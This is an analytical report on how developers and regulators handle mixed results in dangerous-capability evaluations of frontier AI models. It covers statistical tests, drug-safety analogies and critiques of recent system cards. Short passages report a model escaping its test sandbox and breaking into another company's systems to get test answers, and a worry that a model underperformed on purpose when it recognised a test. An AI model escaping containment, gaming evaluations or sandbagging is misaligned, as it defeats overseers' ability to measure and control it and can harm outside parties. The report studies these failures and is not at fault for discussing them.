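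The attacker's existing abilities also matter. CSIS compares them to a partly built ladder, and the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible to a gate. The attacker's money, skills, equipment and contacts provide some of the rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. In the three-step example, there is a 65% chance that the model could supply the missing step to someone who lacked only A, but a 10% chance that it could supply all three steps to a novice. A model with scattered exceedances may therefore help a few experts a great deal but be of little use to most people.

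Cyberattacks and biology differ here because a model can complete every step of a cyberattack on a computer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, gained further privileges and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get answers to the test. CSIS contrasts this with a project that used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers synthesised nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 working viruses, but the project also needed expert biologists, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening.

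A developer can't always tell in advance which steps an attacker will be missing, so it is safer to treat a condition as a single-ability harm if a plausible attacker could supply everything else, even when a novice couldn't complete the whole chain.

### When the developer has to show safety

So far the evaluator has treated the model as safe unless there was strong enough evidence of danger. A developer can also reverse the burden of proof and treat the model as dangerous unless there is strong enough evidence that it is safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing that the models had crossed capability thresholds. The developers who couldn't rule this out did not wait for proof of danger.

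To claim that no condition exceeds the 10-point margin, an evaluator has to show it for every condition with a separate one-sided test. A condition passes if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for the model's lead over the human baseline is below 10 points. With a standard error of 10 points, the model's measured score has to be more than 6.45 points below the baseline.

The claim that the model's lead is below the margin in all twenty conditions needs no correction for multiple tests. Suppose the claim is false because the model's true lead in condition A is above the margin. The evaluator will wrongly declare the model safe only if all twenty conditions pass, and A passes at most 5% of the time. The chance of a false all-clear is therefore at most 5%, however many other conditions there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

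Drug regulators use the same principle to approve generic drugs. These trials have to show that the generic is practically equivalent to the brand-name drug, rather than significantly different from it (Berger and Hsu, 1996, *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*). The generic must deliver neither much less nor much more of the drug, so it has to pass two tests, and each can use the full 5% significance level. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts this with searching for an effect in any one of several tests, which does need a correction for multiple testing.

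The results for the twenty conditions fall into three classes:

| Class | Requirement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Upper limit below the 10-point margin | L to T (nine) |
| Shown above zero | Lead passes a corrected test | A (one) |
| Unresolved | Neither | B to K (ten) |

The developer can't claim that the model is safe, because eleven conditions fail the safety test. It has shown that A is above zero, but not that A exceeds the margin after correction. With much more data, a condition could be shown to be both above zero and below the margin, and it would then count as ruled out.

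Safety is still hard to show even when no correction is needed. If the model and the people performed equally well in every condition, each condition would pass only 26% of the time, and all twenty would almost never pass together. An 80% chance of all twenty passing would require about 770 attempts per side in each condition. At $200 per human attempt, the human baseline would cost about $3.1 million. If the model's true score were 10 points below the people's in every condition, about 190 attempts per side in each would be enough.

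Under this principle, a developer also can't pick out the nine conditions that passed and guarantee each of them, because those would be nine separate claims chosen from twenty, and any of them could be wrong. With a Bonferroni correction, only S and T would be ruled out. The partially pooled estimates are more reassuring because they imply about a 5% chance that at least one of the nine truly exceeds the margin.

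Some harms require every step of a chain. To show that a model can do the whole chain, the evaluator must show a large enough lead over the human baseline at every step, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. To show that the chain is out of the model's reach, the evaluator only has to rule out one step. This needs no correction if the plan named that step in advance as the bottleneck, but it does if the evaluator picked the weakest step after seeing the results. Either way, the conclusion holds only for attackers who can't do that step themselves.

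The developer still has to decide what to do about the ten unresolved conditions. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that judging whether two drugs are equivalent is a decision with consequences, not purely a question of inference, and found that the answer could differ seriously from that of a significance test. Here too, the safety test leaves all ten conditions in the same class, while the decision rule at 20 to 1 would trigger in B to G but not in H to K, whose probabilities of exceeding the margin are between 2% and 4%.

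### False alarms and missed dangers

People who think missed dangers matter most can point out that these tests are insensitive, as OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 study. They can also argue that a few months of unnecessary restrictions are better than risking an attack that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI later acted on this view when it applied its stronger biological and chemical safeguards to ChatGPT agent without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It made the same decision for GPT-5.

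The opposing worry is that frequent alarms erode trust and use up budgets. If a developer tested four new models a year in twenty conditions each, and every model performed exactly as well as people, the chance of at least one nominal exceedance during the year would be 98%. Staff who had seen several false alarms might stop investigating them and miss a real one. Restrictions also withhold a useful model from people doing legitimate work, including defending against attacks.

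The decision rule can include these harms. If each false alarm made later warnings less credible, and this tripled C, the threshold at an original ratio of 20 to 1 would rise from 5% to 13%. The harder problem is that L is mostly a guess, so someone who imagines a terrible enough outcome can justify almost any response. At 100 to 1, the rule would trigger action even in condition M, where the model trailed by 9 points.

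*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, an economics paper by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), shows that how much to correct for multiple tests depends on how research costs grow with the number of hypotheses. If a study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, something like Bonferroni is appropriate, but if costs grow in proportion to the number, no correction is necessary. The paper estimates that drug approval needs some correction, but less than is standard. The same logic might favour stricter correction across prompts than across tasks, because extra prompts are nearly free and extra tasks need expensive human baselines. The argument doesn't transfer directly to AI evaluations, though, because drug companies benefit from positive results and an AI developer may prefer negative ones.

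How much the worries about false alarms and missed dangers matter depends on the response being considered. A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if each leads to a few days of extra testing, but not if it leads to a cancelled release. The risk of missing a dangerous capability is a good reason to investigate condition E, which has a 10% chance of a lead above the margin, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model because of E alone.

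### How drug regulators follow up weak signals

Drug regulators have long faced this problem, because they screen thousands of drugs for many possible side effects. The FDA, the US regulator, receives about two million reports a year of adverse events and product problems. In its simplest method, it calculates the ratio between a side effect's share of the reports for one drug and its share of the reports for all other drugs. If liver injury makes up 1% of one drug's reports and 0.1% of reports for all other drugs, the ratio is 10.

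Such ratios are very noisy when there are few reports, so the FDA also uses a form of partial pooling that shrinks them towards 1. With only one report, even a combination that is 10,000 times more common than expected gets a score close to 1. Clear signals appear much more easily once there are about four reports.

Evaluators can also require several methods to agree. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* counted a signal only if it passed four screening methods, one of which required the lower end of the shrunken interval to exceed 2. It applied no Bonferroni or false discovery rate correction because the screening was meant to generate hypotheses, not confirm them.

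When a signal about a drug appears, FDA staff read individual cases, check other databases and commission further studies, and the agency takes regulatory action when the evidence becomes compelling. It can respond without banning the drug. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, lists possible responses from an FDA draft guide, including closer monitoring, public notices of potential signals, new trials, label changes and special risk-management programmes.

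A suspected link between a COVID-19 vaccine and strokes is an example of an exceedance in one subgroup. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) describes weekly monitoring of health records covering about 12.5 million Americans. For each combination of two vaccines and two age groups, researchers compared strokes in the first three weeks after a booster with strokes in the next three. They had set the cut-off in advance at a one-sided p-value below 0.01, and only one of the four combinations met it. People aged 65 and over who received the Pfizer booster had 130 strokes in the first period and 92 in the second, an adjusted ratio of 1.47 (p = 0.005).

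The signal persisted for seven weeks, though the ratio drifted down from 1.92. Researchers checked the data for errors, read a sample of medical records and tried other comparison groups. Compared with people who hadn't had the booster, the Pfizer group had a similar stroke rate in the first three weeks (a ratio of 1.07) but an unusually low rate in the next three (0.76). Much of the apparent excess may therefore have come from a low baseline, just as a model can seem to excel because the people in one condition happened to do badly.

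The US public health agency CDC (2023) disclosed the signal while these checks were still under way and recommended no change in vaccination. Several other monitoring systems had found no similar signal. Stopping the boosters by mistake would also have led to COVID-19 deaths that the vaccine was preventing, so C in the decision rule was large. Publishing and checking the result took few resources.

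Even disclosure can do harm if it confuses people. Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* criticised the announcement for omitting basic facts, such as the number of strokes (130 among about 550,000 vaccinated people). An AI developer could cause similar confusion by announcing "possible expert-level performance" without giving the number of conditions, the size of the lead or the planned retest.

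Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024), in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, later studied 4,933 strokes and found no increased risk in the first 21 days. But when they extended the period to 42 days, they found new exceedances in a few subgroups. Among people under 65 who had the Pfizer booster and a flu vaccine on the same day, the stroke rate in that period was 2.13 times as high as at other times (95% interval 1.01 to 4.46). After the researchers read the medical records and removed misclassified cases, the estimate rose to 2.34, but the interval widened to 0.97 to 5.65. The result was no longer significant, but it didn't rule out a higher risk, so the researchers were right to recommend further study.

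Most signals from this monitoring system have been false, including nine of the ten from an earlier three-year period. The tenth led to a change in national vaccination policy. But a real warning can justify an early alert. *Measles-mumps-rubella-varicella combination vaccine and the risk of febrile seizures* describes how researchers told the US vaccination committee in February 2008 about preliminary evidence of a doubled risk of seizures, then re-examined the risk with data on twice as many children.

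Waiting for stronger evidence can also delay action. The FDA reports that its data could have revealed a fault in the wires of an implanted heart device in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods detected it. The manufacturer withdrew the product in October 2007. Regulators learn from patients who have already been harmed, and they receive more reports if they wait. A developer worried about a biological weapon can't wait for the first attack, so it has to get more evidence by testing, and may need to restrict the model in the meantime.

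## How do developers and regulators treat mixed results today?

To decide how to treat a new model, Anthropic and OpenAI run many tests, compare some of the scores with human scores or a fixed cut-off, and then weigh everything together. AI developers don't apply an explicit rule like p > C/(C + L) to this decision.

The most detailed recent example is Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

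The automated biology tests have ten cut-offs between them, five for each threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed three of the five in each group:

| Test | Threshold | Cut-off | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | CB-1 | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 | Yes |
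| DNA design, low concern | CB-1 | All 10 targets, by at least one method | 1 of 10 | No |
| DNA design, high concern | CB-1 | All 10 targets, by every method | 1 of 10 | No |
| RNA design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above | Yes |
| RNA prediction | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the 90th | Yes |
| RNA design | CB-2 | Best of 57 people | Not reached | No |
| RNA prediction | CB-2 | Best of 57 people | Not reached | No |
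| Virus-shell prediction | CB-2 | A standard software tool | Above | Yes |

Anthropic compares each score with its cut-off, without a significance test or any correction for the number of tests. It gives 95% intervals for the VCT and the DNA test and plots individual runs for the RNA and virus-shell tests. Its text gives no standard error for the two long virology tasks, so the score of 0.81 is hard to interpret. If the standard error were 0.03, a model with a true score of 0.80 would get 0.81 or more about 37% of the time.

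A developer that treated the twenty invented conditions this way would report six exceedances (A to F) instead of three. A model exactly as good as the people would exceed the baseline in about ten conditions. This may be acceptable for a first screen, but it makes a narrow pass very weak evidence. Several of Mythos 5.1's passes weren't narrow. Its lead on the VCT was 36 points, so a correction for ten comparisons would probably have changed little.

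The DNA test has the opposite problem, because its cut-off requires success on all ten targets. A model with a 90% chance of success on each target, and one try at each, would pass only 35% of the time. Missing the cut-off is therefore weak evidence of safety, although one success in ten is far below it. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in reality.

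### Small changes between models

Anthropic had recently updated the VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for CB-1, and it is probably right, since both models are far above the experts on either version. But changing only the test software moved the gap between them by 7 points, so a reader can't conclude anything from Mythos 5.1 scoring one point below Mythos 5.

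The virus-shell test produced another mixed result. Anthropic ran it under five conditions with different software and data, with eight attempts in each. Only the condition with no extra software or data counts towards the cut-off, so nobody can pick the best of the five. Mythos 5.1 had the highest score of any model in two conditions and did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two others. Anthropic then examined how the two models had worked, found good reasoning in both, and concluded that the lower scores didn't show a loss of relevant ability. This check is sensible, but Anthropic describes doing it only for the conditions where Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5.

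On the RNA task, Anthropic found that two new measures distinguished recent models better than the original ones. It reports the new measures but still applies its cut-offs to the original ones, so the change couldn't affect whether the model passed. One of Mythos 5.1's eight prediction attempts beat the best human, but the cut-offs apply to the average of the attempts. If the attempts differed only by chance, the best of eight would be expected to score about 1.4 standard deviations above that average.

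### What the experts thought

Anthropic also asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 on dangerous scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means the help was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it was like consulting a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4.

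Three ratings are weak evidence of what other chemists would think. If none of three randomly chosen experts gives a 4, up to 63% of all such experts might still do so (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 experts, none of whom gives a 4. The score of 0 could reflect a real weakness in one area of chemistry, or an expert who got little out of the model. Reporting only the average score of 2 would hide the disagreement.

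In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. With only five teams, though, the exercise could hardly have shown that expertise still mattered. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten.

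### How Anthropic reached its two verdicts

Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed the CB-1 threshold. It treats the threshold as crossed because the model is generally more capable than earlier models that it already treated as having crossed it. Anthropic's response includes filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model. In effect, Anthropic puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, so mixed results are enough to justify these measures.

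For CB-2, it does the reverse and looks for positive evidence that the model can replace scarce experts. It judged the threshold not crossed because of four weaknesses:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new.
- It had poor strategic judgement, for example accepting a user's weak plan and missing how errors build up over a long project.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published research had found.
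- It gave overconfident estimates and made plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

As with ruling out one step of a chain, this argument holds only if a team couldn't supply the judgement the model lacks. Anthropic had already treated weak ideas and poor judgement as disqualifying in Mythos 5, so it had in effect named these weaknesses before testing the new model. The problems with research findings and calibration are weaker grounds because they emerged from the latest testing, and evaluators who look hard enough will find some weakness in any model.

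Anthropic acknowledges that the helpful-only version the experts used may have exaggerated the weaknesses, which modestly reduces its confidence. Although Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the borderline result led it to give the model wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5 have.

In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model had not improved on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. Comparing each model with the last one is efficient, but a series of small improvements could eventually cross a threshold without any single step looking important.

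### Exceedances that no longer count

Recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic no longer gives such tests much weight and didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. Instead, it asked whether the model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether it had dramatically accelerated AI progress. Its staff had used the model extensively and thought it was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

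This assessment does give a 95% interval for Mythos 5.1's score on Anthropic's general capability index, which is 162 (158 to 169). However, the index measures broad capability and has no cut-off score for when a model could replace researchers.

In a test of online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

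These decisions may all be correct. A test that every new model passes can't show which one is dangerous, and fooling simulated people isn't the same as fooling real ones. But dropping or discounting tests after models pass them makes the verdict depend more on judgement. The verdict would also be easier to trust if Anthropic had said beforehand that a high score on the simulated campaign would not count.

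For cyberattacks, Anthropic's summary compares Mythos 5.1 only with earlier models. The model did at least as well as Mythos 5 across the internal tests and much better than Opus 5 on almost all of those reported in the card. These results show that cyber capability is high and rising, but not how the model compares with a human attacker.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. A second configuration, Fable, has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, as with earlier versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

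The new biology results include a larger exercise in which people used the model on a research problem for 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle and widespread errors of judgement. The participants' answers are opinions, which are much weaker evidence than a comparison with people who attempted the same task without the model.

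Anthropic again judged that its model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance.

One critic disagrees with Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. If the same standard applied to Mythos 5.2, a best estimate of 1.9 would fall just below it, but the uncertainty would extend well above it. The verdict would then depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. A developer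 that acts only when the best estimate reaches 2 would do nothing, whereas one that has to show the factor is below 2 would have to act. Anthropic could still argue that the acceleration was not sustained.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent updates to both of the company's higher thresholds, which cover automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Developers have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as learning that its wording doesn't match the danger. But a revision makes earlier and later verdicts hard to compare, and when a developer makes one after seeing strong results, readers can't tell whether the model or the standard has changed. Giving the verdict under both the old and new wordings would show them which it was.

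METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task that involved training a small language model and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR was unpaid. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR had reached these conclusions by 23 September, before it completed the company-wide assessment that gave the figure of 1.9.

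### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its verdicts:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the biology tests into those for assessing High capability, those for assessing Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". This grouping shows which tests belong in the same family, and it would be even more useful if readers knew that OpenAI had sorted the tests before seeing the scores.

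Some of the new biology tests are explicitly exploratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. If each prediction were simply right or wrong, a success rate near one half would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, even before allowing for similarities between experiments from the same academic. Another test measures how much simulated laboratory work the model can do alone, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Such tests can reveal something unexpected, but it isn't clear how a given score would affect the verdict.

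According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and showed a small net improvement on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI still treats both models as High. That is the right response, because the small fall could be noise or, as Mowshowitz worries, the model could have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

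OpenAI had already assessed the earlier GPT-6 Astra by combining benchmarks with expert judgement. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on one benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks and 42.4% on another, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare two models, so on their own they don't show that either condition was met. OpenAI worried that the older flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built a new benchmark from flaws discovered between June and August 2026.

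### An outside test of GPT-6.2

SecureBio independently tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version without the outer safety filters scored about 61% on the VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored far above the typical expert on all five knowledge tests.

The new model scored about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and on an updated version of it, and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens. It scored lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. On evading DNA screening, a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor. Two equally capable models would produce about this mix of three rises and three falls by chance. SecureBio reasonably describes the results as "mixed changes" rather than a distinct step up in capability.

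The most important finding was that, with the outer filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening test, while previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Public versions had refused them all along, but people can sometimes get around the outer filters. SecureBio's check therefore led to a real improvement in safeguards, even though it found little change in the model's abilities.

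### Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at two levels, CCLs (Critical Capability Levels) and TCLs. Google also commissioned outside testing and considered whether the model might recognise tests or deliberately underperform. Like OpenAI, Google reports some further tests separately from the main assessments.

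Later that month, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Low scores for Argon would therefore be weak evidence about Carbon, particularly in cybersecurity. High scores would be better evidence, because a stronger successor usually keeps the earlier model's abilities.

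### What critics want to know

Critics had already raised Mowshowitz's question about the missing number in 2025, when they complained that OpenAI considered its o3 model "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make biological weapons without explaining what result would have put it over the threshold. Reports on the other companies' models had similar gaps. Anthropic's cut-offs for individual tests partly address this criticism, because readers can now see which results it considers notable. But the number of passes didn't decide Anthropic's verdicts, since Mythos 5.1 passed three of five cut-offs for each threshold and Anthropic treated only one threshold as crossed.

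Critics also object to the small expert panels. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 included chemistry ratings from three people, and Turner quotes an OpenAI exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at inventing biological threats. Such experts are scarce, and giving more of them access to an unprotected model is risky. But finding two experts unimpressed is compatible with as many as 78% of similar experts being impressed.

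The Mythos 5.1 assessment also drew criticism for having no independent review of its biological and chemical verdicts, although METR examined the model's ability to do AI research. Outside specialists helped build and run the biology tests, which is different from checking the conclusion. Some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, so only a reviewer with access to it could judge whether the four weaknesses outweigh the six passes.

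Elicitation can matter more than any of these problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research. When it recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72, a difference that no correction for multiple tests would match.

Developers have good reasons not to judge mixed results by formula. Anthropic argues that automated tests are necessary but not sufficient, because each covers a limited task and is designed to bring out one skill. They can miss general improvements that make research more productive, and they can't reproduce the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory. A rule such as "act if the model passes six cut-offs" would also treat a 1-point lead on one test as equal to a 36-point lead on another.

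Despite these arguments, a developer could still say in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic could have written that a model would cross CB-2 if, for example, most of a panel of 20 experts found its ideas both new and sound. The experts would still use their judgement, but the company would have less freedom to reinterpret their answers afterwards.

### What the law requires

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

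The code is the more specific of the two about evidence. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, and mentions sample size, statistical significance and power as relevant. Developers must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. This nearly answers Mowshowitz's question, but the full report goes to the regulator and the public may see only a summary. The code sets no error rate and has no rule for handling multiple comparisons.

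SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require confidence intervals, human baselines of a minimum size, or a count of the tests behind a result, so a developer could comply while reporting only that its model "outperformed experts in some areas".

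New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the payments news site The Paypers (2026). The incident deadline is little help with a weak exceedance, which is a test result rather than an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

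NIST's report on 22 models contains the US government's most detailed advice on evaluation statistics, but the advice is voluntary. An auditor would therefore have grounds to object to a missing error bar only if the developer's own framework had promised one.

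## What should a report contain, and what should each pattern of results trigger?

A developer that wanted its framework to promise proper error bars could adopt *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat behind each test, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's scores, the baseline and the interpretation of the results.

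Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point if it also includes most of the rest, and nothing if it misses the minimum. Some criteria are alternatives (a test may have human or automatic graders, for example), so at most 23 apply to any one test. Under the standard, a report that earns less than a full point on any applicable criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to check the work. The points measure only the reporting, so a bad test can get full points if the developer describes it well.

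The standard is stricter about reporting error in the model's score than in the human baseline. A developer needs a confidence interval or something similar to earn even half a point for the model's score, but can earn half a point for the human baseline by reporting the score alone. An interval for the human baseline counts towards full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped write the standard, and the reports came out before it did. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. No report met any of the other seven. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a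 human score but no intervals. A reader of any one report therefore couldn't tell whether the model's lead on that test was larger than the noise.

Google's chart of six tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison was unfair because the virologists had taken a harder version of their test than the model had. Even so, the results were a clear case of scattered exceedances, which the original chart did not show.

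### What the standard leaves out

None of the 28 criteria requires developers to state how many comparisons they made, which ones form a family, or whether they corrected for multiple comparisons. The closest criterion covers alternative testing conditions, such as different tools or safeguards. It requires developers to report the results under those conditions or say that they tried none, partly to discourage cherry-picking. But a developer could report all twenty conditions in the invented example, list three as better than experts, and get full marks without discussing whether chance could explain those three.

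One of the standard's own examples has this problem. An imaginary developer would raise a model's risk level if the model met at least three of five conditions. One condition is scoring above the expert average on two or more benchmarks. A model exactly as good as the experts would meet that condition 81% of the time with five independent benchmarks, and almost always with twenty. The condition would therefore carry almost no information, although the model would still have to meet two others before the developer raised its risk level.

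Newer guidance comes closer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for evaluation reports, asks how uncertainty about the choice of model, the elicitation and the scope of the test could change a comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses multiple tests in uplift studies. It recommends lenient corrections, since strict ones can hide real risks, and reporting raw and corrected p-values together. It also recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. The running example would need about 135 attempts per side in each condition, instead of 50, to have that chance of detecting a true lead of 20 points, even without correction.

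The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers report error margins and err towards further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. It also warns that erratic scores on similar tasks may point to a fault in the test. This warning is good advice if the evaluator then checks both the low and the high scores for the fault, but without that check it gives evaluators an easy excuse to dismiss condition A.

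### A completed report

The template below fills these gaps, using the invented data and the specimen plan. Suppose the developer had also begun a twenty-first condition, U, and dropped it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model lead average experts by more than 10 points in any condition? |
| Model | One named snapshot, helpful-only, no web access |
| Conditions | 21 planned, 20 completed, all listed below |
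| Discarded | Condition U, dropped before scoring because its answer key was wrong; 19 prompts tried on development tasks and not used |
| Human baseline | 50 people with a relevant PhD in each condition, one attempt each; standard error about 7 points |
| Family and correction | All 20 conditions. Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% to choose retests (A and B pass); Holm at 5% to claim a lead above zero (A passes) |
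| Planned results | Three nominal exceedances (A, B and C); average lead −3.3 points, standard error 2.2 |
| Exploratory results | A to D use the same software tool, which testers noticed only after scoring |
| Sensitivity | A's pooled lead is anywhere from about 1 to 21 points, depending on how much true leads vary |
| Changes to the plan | None, apart from dropping U |
| Classification | One condition above zero, ten unresolved, nine ruled out |
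| Decision | Vetted users only, while A, B and C are under retest with 200 new attempts per side, due within six weeks |
| Reason | A and B pass the screening correction, and C has a 35% chance of a lead above the margin |

| Condition | Raw lead (±19.6) | Pooled lead (±13.8) | Chance of a lead above 10 points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +29 | +12.7 | 65% | Above zero |
| B | +21 | +8.8 | 43% | Unresolved |
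| C | +18 | +7.3 | 35% | Unresolved |
| D | +8 | +2.3 | 14% | Unresolved |
| E | +5 | +0.8 | 10% | Unresolved |
| F | +3 | −0.2 | 7% | Unresolved |
| G | 0 | −1.7 | 5% | Unresolved |
| H | −2 | −2.7 | 4% | Unresolved |
| I | −4 | −3.6 | 3% | Unresolved |
| J | −5 | −4.1 | 2% | Unresolved |
| K | −6 | −4.6 | 2% | Unresolved |
| L | −8 | −5.6 | 1% | Ruled out |
| M | −9 | −6.1 | 1% | Ruled out |
| N | −11 | −7.1 | Under 1% | Ruled out |
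| O | −12 | −7.6 | Under 1% | Ruled out |
| P | −14 | −8.6 | Under 1% | Ruled out |
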